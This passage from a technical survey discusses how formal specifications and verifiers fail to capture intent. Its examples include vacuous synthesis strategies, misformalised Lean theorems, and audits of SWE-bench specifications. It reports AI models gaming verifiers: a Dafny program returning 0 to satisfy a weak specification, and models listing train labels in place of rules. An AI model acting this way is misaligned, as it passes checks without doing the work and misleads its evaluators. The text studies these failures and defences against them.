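The test also misses specifications that are too weak but not vacuous. Suppose two clients share a file, and the server grants each request the moment it arrives, even while the other client is writing. The requirement holds for both clients, and replacing either part of it makes it fail, so neither pass is vacuous. The specification lacks a clause forbidding simultaneous access, and changing the existing clauses will not reveal the omission.

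### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

A system that blocks every request can result from an engineer's mistake or from an algorithm's systematic search. In *reactive synthesis*, an algorithm builds a program that satisfies a temporal formula, without using training, data or a reward. It treats the task as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs at each step and the program chooses the outputs. The program wins a run if the formula holds in it. The algorithm looks for a strategy that wins every run, and such a strategy is a correct program.

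Few useful programs can keep their promises in every conceivable environment, so developers write the specification as $A \rightarrow G$: if the environment satisfies the assumptions $A$, then the system must satisfy the guarantees $G$. Consider a machine that takes in parts through a gate. Write $a$ for "a part arrives", $o$ for "the gate is open" and $f$ for "a finished product leaves". The developer assumes that parts keep arriving and that none comes through a closed gate, and she wants finished products to keep leaving:

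$$\bigl(\Box\Diamond a \;\wedge\; \Box(a \rightarrow o)\bigr) \rightarrow \Box\Diamond f.$$

The program controls the gate. If it keeps the gate shut forever, it cannot be true both that parts keep arriving and that no part passes through a closed gate, so the assumptions fail in every run. The implication is then true in every run, and the program satisfies the specification even though the machine never makes anything.

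Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-Friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, write that synthesis tools often produce such strategies, which are formally correct but do not capture what the designer meant. This fully meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, and it requires only a search procedure and a formula with a loophole.

One remedy is to test the assumptions beforehand. Klein and Pnueli (2010), in *Revisiting Synthesis of GR(1) Specifications*, call an environment *well-separated* if the system cannot force it to violate its own assumptions. The synthesis algorithm can run the basic test before any program exists if one replaces $G$ with "false", the same substitution used in vacuity detection. If some program satisfies $A \rightarrow \mathrm{false}$, it also satisfies $A \rightarrow G$, whatever $G$ is, by forcing the environment to violate $A$.

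The developer can then repair the assumption. In the gate example, she could assume only that parts keep arriving *if the gate keeps opening*. Shutting the gate no longer breaks the assumption, so the program must still produce finished products, and it has to let parts in to make them.

Another remedy is to change what counts as a solution. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers, Jacobs and Könighofer, 2014) proposed four goals for a synthesised system: it should be correct, do its work, if it can, even when the assumptions fail, keep trying when success is not certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. The paper argued that every approach then available failed to meet at least one of these goals. Majumdar and colleagues later gave an algorithm that accepts only programs which always leave the environment able to meet its recurring obligations, such as delivering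 parts. Its worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the usual algorithm's.

But a ban on obstruction can be too strict. A safe machine should shut its gate while somebody's hand is inside, and if the hand never moves, the gate should stay shut. The developer would have to assume that people eventually take their hands out, and that assumption could also be wrong.

### Misformalised mathematics

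The best counts of defective specifications come from mathematics, where people now write formal statements in large numbers and AI systems try to prove them. Interpreting these counts requires knowing which errors make a statement easier to prove. Every clause in a program's specification is a requirement, so omitting one makes the specification weaker. A theorem also has hypotheses, and omitting one of those makes the theorem harder to prove, and often false. A theorem becomes easier to prove when a hypothesis is added or part of the conclusion is dropped.

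A prover can still exploit a false statement wherever a disproof counts as a solution. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran an AI prover on 236 statements that a public collection listed as open. The prover settled eight of them. It also found short disproofs of several that did not express the intended conjecture, including a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

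*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. The paper sorts misformalisations by where the error arose. At the translation level, the formal version misstates an informal statement that was accurate and explicit. At the underspecified level, the informal statement leaves out something that its readers would supply. At the source level, the informal statement itself is not what its author intended. The paper divides these levels into six types and counts 291 corrected cases.

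| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean reads the text differently from its writer, for instance because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean definition behaves in a way the writer overlooked, as subtraction does on natural numbers | 103 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer gets the content wrong, for instance by omitting a stated hypothesis | 140 |
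| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source leaves out a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it, often through a typo | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a real error or is clearly not what its author intended | 1 |

Translation errors make up 87 percent of the total. That share may be somewhat too high, because a Lean expert who doesn't know the field will notice a misplaced bracket more easily than an error in the source.

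One semantic error concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. The formal definition required every coefficient to be odd, including those above the polynomial's degree, which are 0 in Lean. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The one mathematical error was in the source of Erdős problem 728, which omitted an upper bound and so made the literal question trivial.

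*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) gives another count. On 2 October 2026 the collection held 3,604 formalised statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations, about one for every seven statements. This isn't an error rate, because a statement can need several fixes and some errors remain undiscovered. Firsching and colleagues evidently count differently, since their larger total includes 2,752 small tests and supporting results.

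Auditing a fixed sample gives a better idea of how many errors remain. Firsching and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen statements that were not open conjectures and found that at least 14 were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as stated, and three were weaker than intended. So most of the errors would not have given a prover an undeserved success. But 43 of the 100 statements were tests or basic supporting results, so the error rate may be higher among research statements.

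#### Contradictory hypotheses in CombiBench

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe a vacuous theorem from an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems. The original problem concerns an infinite word $W$ in the letters a and b, which repeats with minimal period $N$, where $N > 2^n$ for some positive whole number $n$. To express that $N$ is minimal, the formal statement required that no smaller number be a period:

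$$\forall N' < N,\ \neg\,\mathrm{Periodic}(W, N').$$

The number 0 is smaller than $N$, and in Lean it counts as a period of every word, because shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The hypothesis therefore contradicts the definition of a period. A model used this contradiction to derive the conclusion in a few lines, without doing any of the combinatorics. Replacing $N' < N$ with $0 < N' < N$ repairs the statement, and CombiBench has since corrected it.

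Ammanamanchi and colleagues built a checker that takes a theorem of the form $H \rightarrow C$ and tries to prove that the hypotheses $H$ cannot all be true. This amounts to replacing $C$ with "false", as in model checking. They ran it with other automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 statements. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate. Half of the certified defects were axioms, all in one benchmark, that a prover could simply cite. Several of the 13 versions are copies of one another, so these figures do not give a defect rate.

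The defects can lower or raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two AI provers on 20 statements with certified defects that made them unprovable. The provers solved none of them, but after the statements were corrected, one solved three and the other solved two. In a different benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so an overall score can look reasonable even when a benchmark contains both.

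Auditors can also misjudge a formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the formalization of a textbook exercise on linear maps as an example of a missing hypothesis, because they say the result holds only in finite dimensions. It holds in every dimension given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses freely, so the formal statement, though more general than the exercise, is true.

#### Fifty theorems from the Annals

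Browning and colleagues took more care than most projects can manage. Over ten months they formalised by hand the main results of 50 papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal in the field. Mathematicians with Lean experience reviewed every statement in depth. The team then ran AI audits, first with Claude Fable 5, then with GPT-5.6 Sol, then with Claude Fable 5 again.

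For 32 of the papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For seven, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false. For example, one theorem about polynomials of degree $n$ fails for $n = 2$. For the remaining 11, the audits found mistakes in the formalisation, which the team fixed before releasing the statements.

More than a fifth of the statements were still wrong after expert review. The team had started with papers whose results are easiest to state in Lean, so the error rate might be higher for results that are harder to state. But by early October 2026, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements and nobody had reported another misformalisation. This is moderately good evidence against further errors, because a surprisingly short proof of a deep theorem would have drawn attention to its statement.

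### Erdős problem 124

People can disagree about whether a formal statement expresses the intention even when it matches its source. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, posted to a Lean discussion forum on 30 November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported that Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, had solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős without help. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was correct.

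Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, answered the same day. The proof was correct, and the formal statement matched a question that Erdős had asked in two 1997 problem collections. But the original 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li contained a harder version, which Aristotle's proof did not appear to settle. Both versions ask whether all large enough whole numbers are sums of distinct powers of certain given numbers, but only the easier version allows the zeroth power, which is 1. Bloom said the easier version was about as difficult as a competition problem, and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously before.

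Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the statement a misformalisation, weaker than what Erdős intended, but Bloom's account does not support this. The Lean text agreed with the 1997 wording, so any error was in the source. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. He added that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If they had, Erdős may have meant to ask the easier question.

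According to Firsching and colleagues, the formal statement initially included an unintended extra hypothesis, which could have made the theorem easier to prove, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. Aristotle therefore solved a problem that Erdős had posed in print, but not the conjecture in the 1996 paper.

### Training against a defective specification

A synthesis algorithm finds loopholes by exhaustive search. Reinforcement learning can find them by trial and error, because it rewards every output the verifier accepts, whatever the reason it passed. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, saw this while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, to write programs in Dafny. Dafny has a built-in verifier that checks each program against conditions on its inputs and outputs.

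Tan used 618 programming problems for training and another 265 for validation, all from the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. Each problem contained a task in English, a formal specification and an empty program body for the model to fill in. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. To block the obvious ways to cheat, a separate check gave 0 to any program that altered the specification or switched off verification.

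The mean reward on the validation problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. A program that compiles but doesn't verify also earns some reward, so between 53 and 58 percent of the programs verified at the peak. Tan then read the outputs that the training software had logged throughout the run for five validation problems. The programs had become very short, and later in training they hardly changed.

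The specification for a problem about packing cowbells required only that the result be at least 0, so the verifier correctly accepted the model's program, which returned 0. The specification for a problem about the remaining area of a farm defined a helper function that computed $ab - a - b + 1$ and required the result to equal that function's output, and the model's program called the helper function.

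Tan treats both as specification hacking, but only the cowbell program fails its user, because it does not solve the problem. The farm program returns the right area, so a user would have no complaint. It defeats only the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to work out algorithms. A specification that leaks the answer is a poor training exercise, but the leak does not make it too weak. Dafny can forbid compiled code to call a helper that gives away the answer, though a model could still copy the formula.

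To remove such tasks, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark for how faithful each specification was, how much of the solution it gave away and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. In a new training run on these, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to a peak of 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. A later version, which let the model read the verifier's error messages and try again, raised the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

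The gap between 0.581 and 0.247 does not measure how much the first model had gamed, because the filtered tasks also came from more sources, excluded the easiest problems, and required a different answer format. The diagnosis is based on five problems. Tan's experiment shows that the model learned to exploit these loopholes during training and that the verifier gave them full reward, but it does not show what share of the verified programs relied on them.

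*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to count such cases. In its tasks, a model reads descriptions of several trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and must write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the listed trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. A model can therefore pass by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" and so on, which repeats the labels without explaining them. The prompt included an explicit instruction to find the underlying pattern, but the checker doesn't test for one.

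To expose such answers, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left their colours and other attributes unchanged, and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails because those names no longer exist. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the usual checker but fails after the renaming.

Helff and colleagues found shortcuts in the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, the models they classify as trained by reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, but none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. Together, the models took 40 shortcuts in the benchmark's ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini took none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In some answers, the list was disguised as a rule, such as that a train is eastbound if it contains this particular car or that one.

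These comparisons cover only one kind of puzzle, and the model families differ in much more than their training method. Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the cause with a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of the same base model and changed only the checker that supplied the reward. With the usual checker, a gap opened partway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned under the renaming test, and the gap kept growing. With the renaming test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

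The renaming test is itself a specification, and it can also be gamed. A model could describe each eastbound train by its full set of attributes and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train fits any of the descriptions, this answer passes the test under every renaming, even though it just lists the trains, as the original shortcut did. Limiting the rule's length would exclude most such answers, but it might also reject a long rule that is correct.

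## Checking a formal specification against what people meant

No proof can show that a specification is adequate, but a developer can collect evidence about whether it is. People often judge a particular program more reliably than a formula. For example, someone who can't tell whether a page of logic describes sorting will see that a program that always returns the empty list does not sort. Most methods for checking a specification therefore use concrete programs, inputs or outputs to compare what the specification accepts with what people would accept. Researchers call the translation of an informal request into a checkable statement *intent formalisation* or *specification autoformalisation*.

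### From a bug report to a proof

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. In the original benchmark, an AI agent edits a project's code, and hidden tests check whether its edit (the *patch*) resolves the issue. For every issue, Ma and colleagues had AI agents write a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. They did this in three verification languages: Nagini, which checks annotated Python; Velvet, a small language inside Lean; and Lean itself.

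One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a charting library. A user complained that when Matplotlib draws a histogram in its "step" style, the axis doesn't adjust to fit the whole histogram. Matplotlib was computing the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points, so it cut off parts of the plot.

The formal specification describes a function that takes a list $V$ of points and returns the four sides of a box. If the list is not empty, the box must contain every point:

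$$\forall (x,y) \in V:\quad x_{\min} \le x \le x_{\max} \;\wedge\; y_{\min} \le y \le y_{\max}.$$

Each side must also touch at least one point. Without that clause, a program could return an enormous box around everything.

The program calls an older function that samples the points. The agents did not verify that function. They assumed as an axiom that in its "keep all" mode it returns every point in the original order. The program takes the first point as its box and widens the box as it goes through the others. Lean accepted a proof that, given the axiom, this program meets the specification. A Python patch makes the same change in Matplotlib, and the hidden tests run on that patch.

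The specification does not mention histograms. Somebody had to work out that a complaint about an axis was about the bounding box of a list of points, and the proof does not cover that step. The agents had help with that step because they could see the developers' patch and the hidden tests while they wrote the specification.

### Trying to break a specification

The simplest check is whether the specification rejects a program known to be wrong, such as the code from before a reported bug was fixed. In the Matplotlib example, the old code can miss an outlying point, which violates the requirement that the box contain every point. Ma and colleagues built 1,709 such programs for the 500 issues, and all of them failed verification. This shows that the specifications exclude the reported bugs, but not that they exclude others.

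A specification that rejects every program would also pass this check, so the verifier must accept some correct programs too. These should include programs written differently from the original solution, such as one that finds the sides of the box by sorting the coordinates. Ma and colleagues collected 7,854 correct programs and 15,628 wrong ones for SWE-bench Verified and a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The verifier classified them all correctly, but the agents had revised each specification until it passed, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks.

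*Mutation testing* generates wrong programs automatically by making one small change at a time to a correct program. Each changed program is called a mutant. The Matplotlib program contains the instruction "if $x < x_{\min}$, replace $x_{\min}$ with $x$". Changing $<$ to $>$ makes it compute the wrong side of the box, so the specification should reject that mutant. But changing $<$ to $\le$ doesn't affect the output, so an adequate specification will accept the mutant. For this reason, Ma and colleagues required each specification to reject at least 80 percent of its mutants rather than all of them. The specifications accepted 211 of the 25,457 mutants.

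Mutation testing is good at finding details missing from a specification, but a mutant still does most of the job, while a program that games its specification may do none of it. For example, no change to a single operator will turn a normal sorting program into one that always returns the empty list. Mutants also differ from the original only in the functions that the specification describes, so testing them can't show that the specification should also have described another function.

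Ma and colleagues told an AI agent to attack a specification by writing a program that a reader of the issue would call wrong but that still verifies. Running the verifier shows whether the attack worked, so nobody has to trust the agent's opinion of the specification. If the attack works, the specification is redesigned. Ma and colleagues warn against just adding a condition that excludes the attacker's program, because a specification repaired this way gradually stops describing the task. In the final audit of about 3,000 specifications, the attackers broke two and reached no conclusion on two others, and the release excludes all four.

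Another agent looks for cases where the specification conflicts with the issue. Running a program cannot fully settle whether they conflict, because someone has to interpret the issue.

### What SWE-Proof found

Ma and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 issues. Without extra help, its patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0 percent of them. For each patch that passed, an auditing agent tried to write a new test that the developers' patch would pass and the model's would fail. Only 58.2 percent of the 500 issues had a patch that also passed this audit.

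The difference is 26.8 percent of all 500 issues, or about 31.5 percent of the patches that passed the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues report that about a quarter of test-passing patches were flawed, which is closer to the share of all issues. Some of the patches counted as flawed may be acceptable, since an issue can leave open a choice that the developers and the model made differently. But the auditor may also have missed some real faults.

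The next comparison varied what the model received before it wrote its patch:

| What the model received | Issues resolved, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue and the code | 85.0% |
| Also a verifier, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6%, depending on the verification language |
| Also the functions and files that need editing | 88.2% |
| Also a correct specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2%, averaging 95.1% |

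The model gained 10.1 points when it received a correct specification, but writing its own did not help. Of that gain, 3.2 points came from the specification showing which functions need editing. Some of the remaining 6.9 points may come from information missing from the issue. In one scikit-learn issue, the user suggests capping a threshold at 1, but the developers set it to infinity. The hidden test requires that value, which no one could have derived from the issue. Ma and colleagues allowed the specification to include such facts in 11 to 37 of the 500 cases, depending on the language.

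They also audited the specifications that the model had written for itself. On average, 56 percent passed (46.0 percent in Nagini, 60.0 percent in Velvet and 61.4 percent in Lean). Yet they also report that the audit rejected 50.5 percent of specifications for issues the model resolved and 92.3 percent for issues it failed to resolve. If the model resolved about 85 percent of issues, those rates imply that only about 43 percent of specifications passed.

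The figures differ because they describe different specifications. The 56 percent comes from a run in which the model wrote a specification and a program to satisfy it, but no patch. The 92.3 and 50.5 percent come from runs in which it also had to resolve the issue. According to an appendix, the audit rejected close to two thirds of the specifications in those runs. This doesn't match the 57 percent, and Ma and colleagues don't explain why.

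A difficult issue makes both a bad specification and a bad patch more likely, so the gap between 92.3 and 50.5 percent does not show that bad specifications cause bad patches. The experiment in which the model received a correct specification is better evidence that specifications matter.

The specifications failed most often by leaving out behaviour the issue required, which happened in 42.5 percent of them on average. Another 13.1 percent ruled out correct behaviour, and only 3.9 percent accepted a faulty version of a function they described. A model can therefore describe each function it covers accurately and still leave most of a task unconstrained, and a program that verifies against such a specification may be wrong in the parts it doesn't cover.

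### Where the guarantee stops

SWE-Proof is meant to guarantee that if a program verifies against the specification, the equivalent Python patch passes the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues state plainly that this claim "is not a proof", and they name three places where it depends on other evidence:

- The specification may not match the intention. They write that no guarantee is possible here, and rely on the attacks and test programs described above.
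- An axiom may be false of the existing code it describes. They tested the axioms by running the real functions, and collected 25.7 million observations without finding a violation in any released specification.
- The verified program may not behave like the patched Python code. They compared the two on about 188 million inputs and found no disagreement. For Velvet and Lean, however, the comparison used a Python translation of the verified program, which they call the weakest link in the guarantee.

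Even if all three hold, the guarantee covers only what the specification languages can express. The agents could not build a useful specification in any of the three languages for 22 of the 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Most of those tasks only rename or move code, and the specifications constrain the values a program computes, not the names it uses. A few involve side effects, which the textbook definition of sorting also left out.

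Ma and colleagues also tested whether plain English would work as well as a formal specification. They gave the model a structured list of requirements in English, and 97.8 percent of its patches passed the hidden tests, but only 80.0 percent also passed an adversarial audit. With formal specifications, the corresponding drop averaged 0.9 points. They conclude that the specification has to be formal to close the gap. But they checked the two groups of patches differently. Auditors compared the English group's patches directly with the developers' patch, whereas in the formal group a verifier checked a separate program and AI judges decided whether the patch matched it. A fairer comparison would put both groups' patches through the same adversarial audit.

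### Specifications that accept too much or too little

For small problems, human-written tests can replace AI auditors. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write specifications in Verus, the Rust verifier, for 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each specification has a *precondition*, which defines the allowed inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the right outputs for each allowed input.

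One of their examples is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns $-1$ if the number is absent. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. A postcondition that only requires a 20 at the returned position is too weak, because it also accepts position 3. A postcondition that always requires a valid position is too strict, because it rejects $-1$ when the number is absent.

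A stricter precondition, by contrast, weakens the guarantee, just as an extra hypothesis weakens a theorem. If the precondition requires every number to be strictly larger than the one before, the list above is not an allowed input. A program verified under that precondition could return position 3 for this list, and the proof would still be valid.

Agarwal and colleagues tested for both kinds of error by collecting allowed and forbidden inputs, along with right and wrong outputs. Many of these came from Codeforces "hacks", in which a contestant submits an input designed to break a rival's program that has already passed the official tests. If the hack works, the rival's output is a realistic wrong answer that the specification should reject. A Verus specification is a logical formula and doesn't normally run, so they extended a Verus feature that turns specifications into executable code.

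Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1 percent, and three open-weight models for between 21.5 and 25.5 percent. Many of the open-weight models' failures were specifications that did not compile. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so the ranking matters less than the kinds of error. If the tests had included only allowed inputs and correct outputs, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent. Nearly a fifth of its specifications therefore accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't.

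A model can often solve a problem that it cannot specify correctly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and every input had a single right output. The model solved 153 of them in Python. It was also unreliable at assessing its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 incorrect ones that compiled. In SWE-Proof, this unreliability is more likely to affect judgements about whether a specification covers the whole issue than attacks that consist of programs a verifier can run.

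### Proving that a task contradicts its tests

A coding task usually comes with a description and a set of tests, and both are evidence of what was intended. If they contradict each other, as in the programming problems that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues used, an agent can pass the tests only by departing from the description. In *SPECGUARD*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to detect such contradictions before an agent starts work.

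One AI agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean tries to verify

$$\neg\exists f:\; \mathrm{Spec}(f) \wedge \mathrm{Test}(f),$$

which means that no program $f$ satisfies both. If this succeeds, the proof serves as a certificate of the conflict.

In one example, the web framework Django should print years with four digits, so the year 1 becomes 0001. Biyani and Dvijotham used a version of the task with a corrupted test that requires 001. The agent's specification pads every year with zeros to four digits, so it gives 0001, and Lean certifies that this conflicts with the test.

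They ran the system on 349 SWE-bench tasks with corrupted tests. Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol detected 57.0 percent of the conflicts and certified 51.1 percent. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1 percent of cases and was inconclusive in the rest. It also reported a conflict on 6.0 percent of the original tasks. Claude Fable 5 detected the most conflicts, 72.8 percent, but certified 49.6 percent, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

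For comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the tasks directly, by majority vote over five answers. This detected 60.2 percent of the conflicts, slightly more than the formal method did with the same model, but it missed the rest without ever reporting uncertainty. The formal method's advantage is that it produces checkable evidence and often indicates when it has none.

The certificates depend on accurate translations. Someone with professional experience of Lean examined 60 of them and found 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one case, a Matplotlib test had been corrupted so that it expected an error. The agent's connecting code returned "false" without reading the test's expected result, and Lean accepted the certificate. The conflict was real, but the theorem would have held whatever result the test expected.

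Biyani and Dvijotham also tested the system on 22 naturally occurring conflicts from recent GitHub projects. It reported nine, eight of them with certificates, was inconclusive on twelve, and missed one.

A conflict certificate does not establish which text is wrong, and Biyani and Dvijotham assume that the description is right. More importantly for gaming, the method cannot find tests that are merely too weak. For example, Tan's cowbell specification, which accepted any non-negative number, does not contradict its problem, because the correct answer is non-negative.

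### Is agreement evidence of adequacy or of shared error?

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how often two AI agents formalise the same text in compatible ways. The texts were 96 sets of clinical trial eligibility criteria, such as minimum ages. One agent, the specifier, wrote a Dafny formula defining who is eligible. The other, the implementer, wrote a program to decide eligibility, and Dafny checked the program against the formula.

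In an initial version, both agents received the same list of facts extracted from the text. The program verified on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the specifications also passed mutation tests. Maji concludes that the agents had no opportunity to disagree. If the list had contained "over 18" where the trial specified "18 or over", both agents would have copied the mistake. Mutation tests would have missed it because they alter the mistaken version.

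Maji then had each agent read the original text separately. The implementer was given the names and types of the variables in the formula but not its thresholds. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the program passed verification for 54 of the 91 documents that allowed a comparison (59.3 percent). In 26.4 percent, the agents extracted contradictory conditions, and in 14.3 percent, one agent missed conditions that the other included. The agents agreed on 78.6 percent of texts with one to three conditions but 15.4 percent of texts with eight or more.

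Newer models did not agree more often. GPT-5.6-luna as specifier and GPT-5.4-mini as implementer agreed on 34.4 percent of the documents. GPT-4.1-nano as specifier and the stronger GPT-4.1-mini as implementer agreed on 53.0 percent, but only 14.3 percent with the roles reversed. In one of those agreements, the implementer's program called the specifier's formula, so it would have matched any formula.

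These percentages do not measure how ambiguous the texts are, because Maji told the specifier to read literally and the implementer to infer what the trial's designers meant, which encouraged some disagreement. The study also had no correct answer to compare with, so it can't show how often the readings that agreed were correct.

Agreement between two formalisations is weaker evidence that they are right when wrong formalisations tend to agree too. Suppose each is right 56 percent of the time, the pass rate in SWE-Proof, and their chances of being right are independent. Both are then right about 31 percent of the time and both wrong about 19 percent of the time. Suppose also that right formalisations always agree. Agreement then raises the chance that they are right from 56 to 94 percent if two wrong ones agree in one case in ten, but only to 62 percent if two wrong ones always agree. If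 the two agents writing them always succeed or fail together, and make the same mistake when they fail, agreement provides no evidence that the formalisations are right.

Two agents are especially likely to make the same mistake when that mistake is an omission. Agents that forget an age limit will produce identical formulas, whereas agents that get the limit wrong may choose different numbers. Omission was the main fault in SWE-Proof, so agreement between agents is weakest as evidence where models most often fail. Giving the agents different information helps, as Biyani and Dvijotham did by hiding the tests from the agent that wrote the specification. However, the same model filled all three roles in each of their runs, so the agents could still be prone to the same misreadings.

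Disagreement between two specifications is more informative. In one SWE-Proof issue, Django should clear an object's identifier from memory after deleting the object from a database. The Nagini specification requires exactly one deletion command and requires the object to stay unchanged if the database rejects the command. The Velvet specification requires only that the identifier be cleared and the reported count be correct, and its formal model contains no database. Both specifications passed all the checks, but a patch that sends two deletion commands would violate only the Nagini one. Comparing them shows that someone must decide whether two commands are acceptable, which the other checks missed. The developers can decide this without reading either specification.

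Evidence from outside the models can also show whether they agree because they are right. When Ma and colleagues had a stronger model repeat their audit, its three independent votes agreed closely, but this could reflect a shared bias. The verdicts were also strongly associated with whether the model's patch passed the hidden tests, which the auditors had not seen. Because people wrote those tests, the association is better evidence than the votes alone that the audit detects real faults.

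### Inferring the intention from behaviour

Another approach is to skip the written specification and learn what a person wants from what she does. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Ng and Russell (2000) set out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would be optimal, but many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

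Suppose a driver takes the coast road to work every morning instead of the motorway. She may like the view or dislike the toll. Both explanations fit her behaviour, but they imply different choices if the toll is abolished, so an assistant that had learned the wrong explanation would then plan the wrong route.

A reward of zero for everything also fits, because every choice is then equally good. So does any positive multiple of a reward that fits. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a larger family. Let $R(s,a,s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching state $s'$. Let $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determine how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. For any bounded function $F$ that gives each state a number, define

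$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma F(s') - F(s).$$

Over an endless run that starts in state $s_0$, the added terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma F(s_{t+1}) - F(s_t)\bigr) = -F(s_0).$$

The total changes by the same amount whatever the person does, so the same behaviour is optimal under $R$ and $R'$, and the ambiguity between them is harmless. The ambiguity between the view and the toll does matter, and an observer can resolve it only by seeing the driver in a situation where the two explanations predict different choices.

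All this assumes that people choose optimally. If they can make mistakes, the observer also has to infer how their choices relate to what they want. For example, a chess player who keeps losing may be trying to win but playing badly, or may be losing on purpose.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this problem precise. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action in each situation. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns rewards into policies. The observer sees only $\pi$ and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Three absurd pairs always fit:

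- a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward

So the person may want nothing, want exactly what she does, or want the opposite of everything she does.

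A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the object in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits also determines the policy, since one only has to apply $p$ to $R$. So $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c_1$, where $c_1$ is a constant.
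2. A short, fixed program can build each of the absurd pairs from $\pi$. So $K(\text{absurd pair}) \le K(\pi) + c_2$.
3. Combining the two, an absurd pair is at most $c_1 + c_2$ longer than the simplest pair of all.

The constants do not depend on the person's behaviour, and they are small compared with a description of how someone would act in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the correct pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it also contains information about which actions were mistakes.

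Choosing a programming language because it makes the sensible explanation slightly shorter would build the desired conclusion into the measure of simplicity. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the observer in the argument already has the complete policy, and neither does watching more people, since the same construction works for all their policies at once.

The result shows that an observer cannot tell what other people want from behaviour and simplicity alone. It does not rule out telling with the help of further assumptions, for example that people who express regret usually did make a mistake. Such assumptions may be very plausible, but someone has to judge them.

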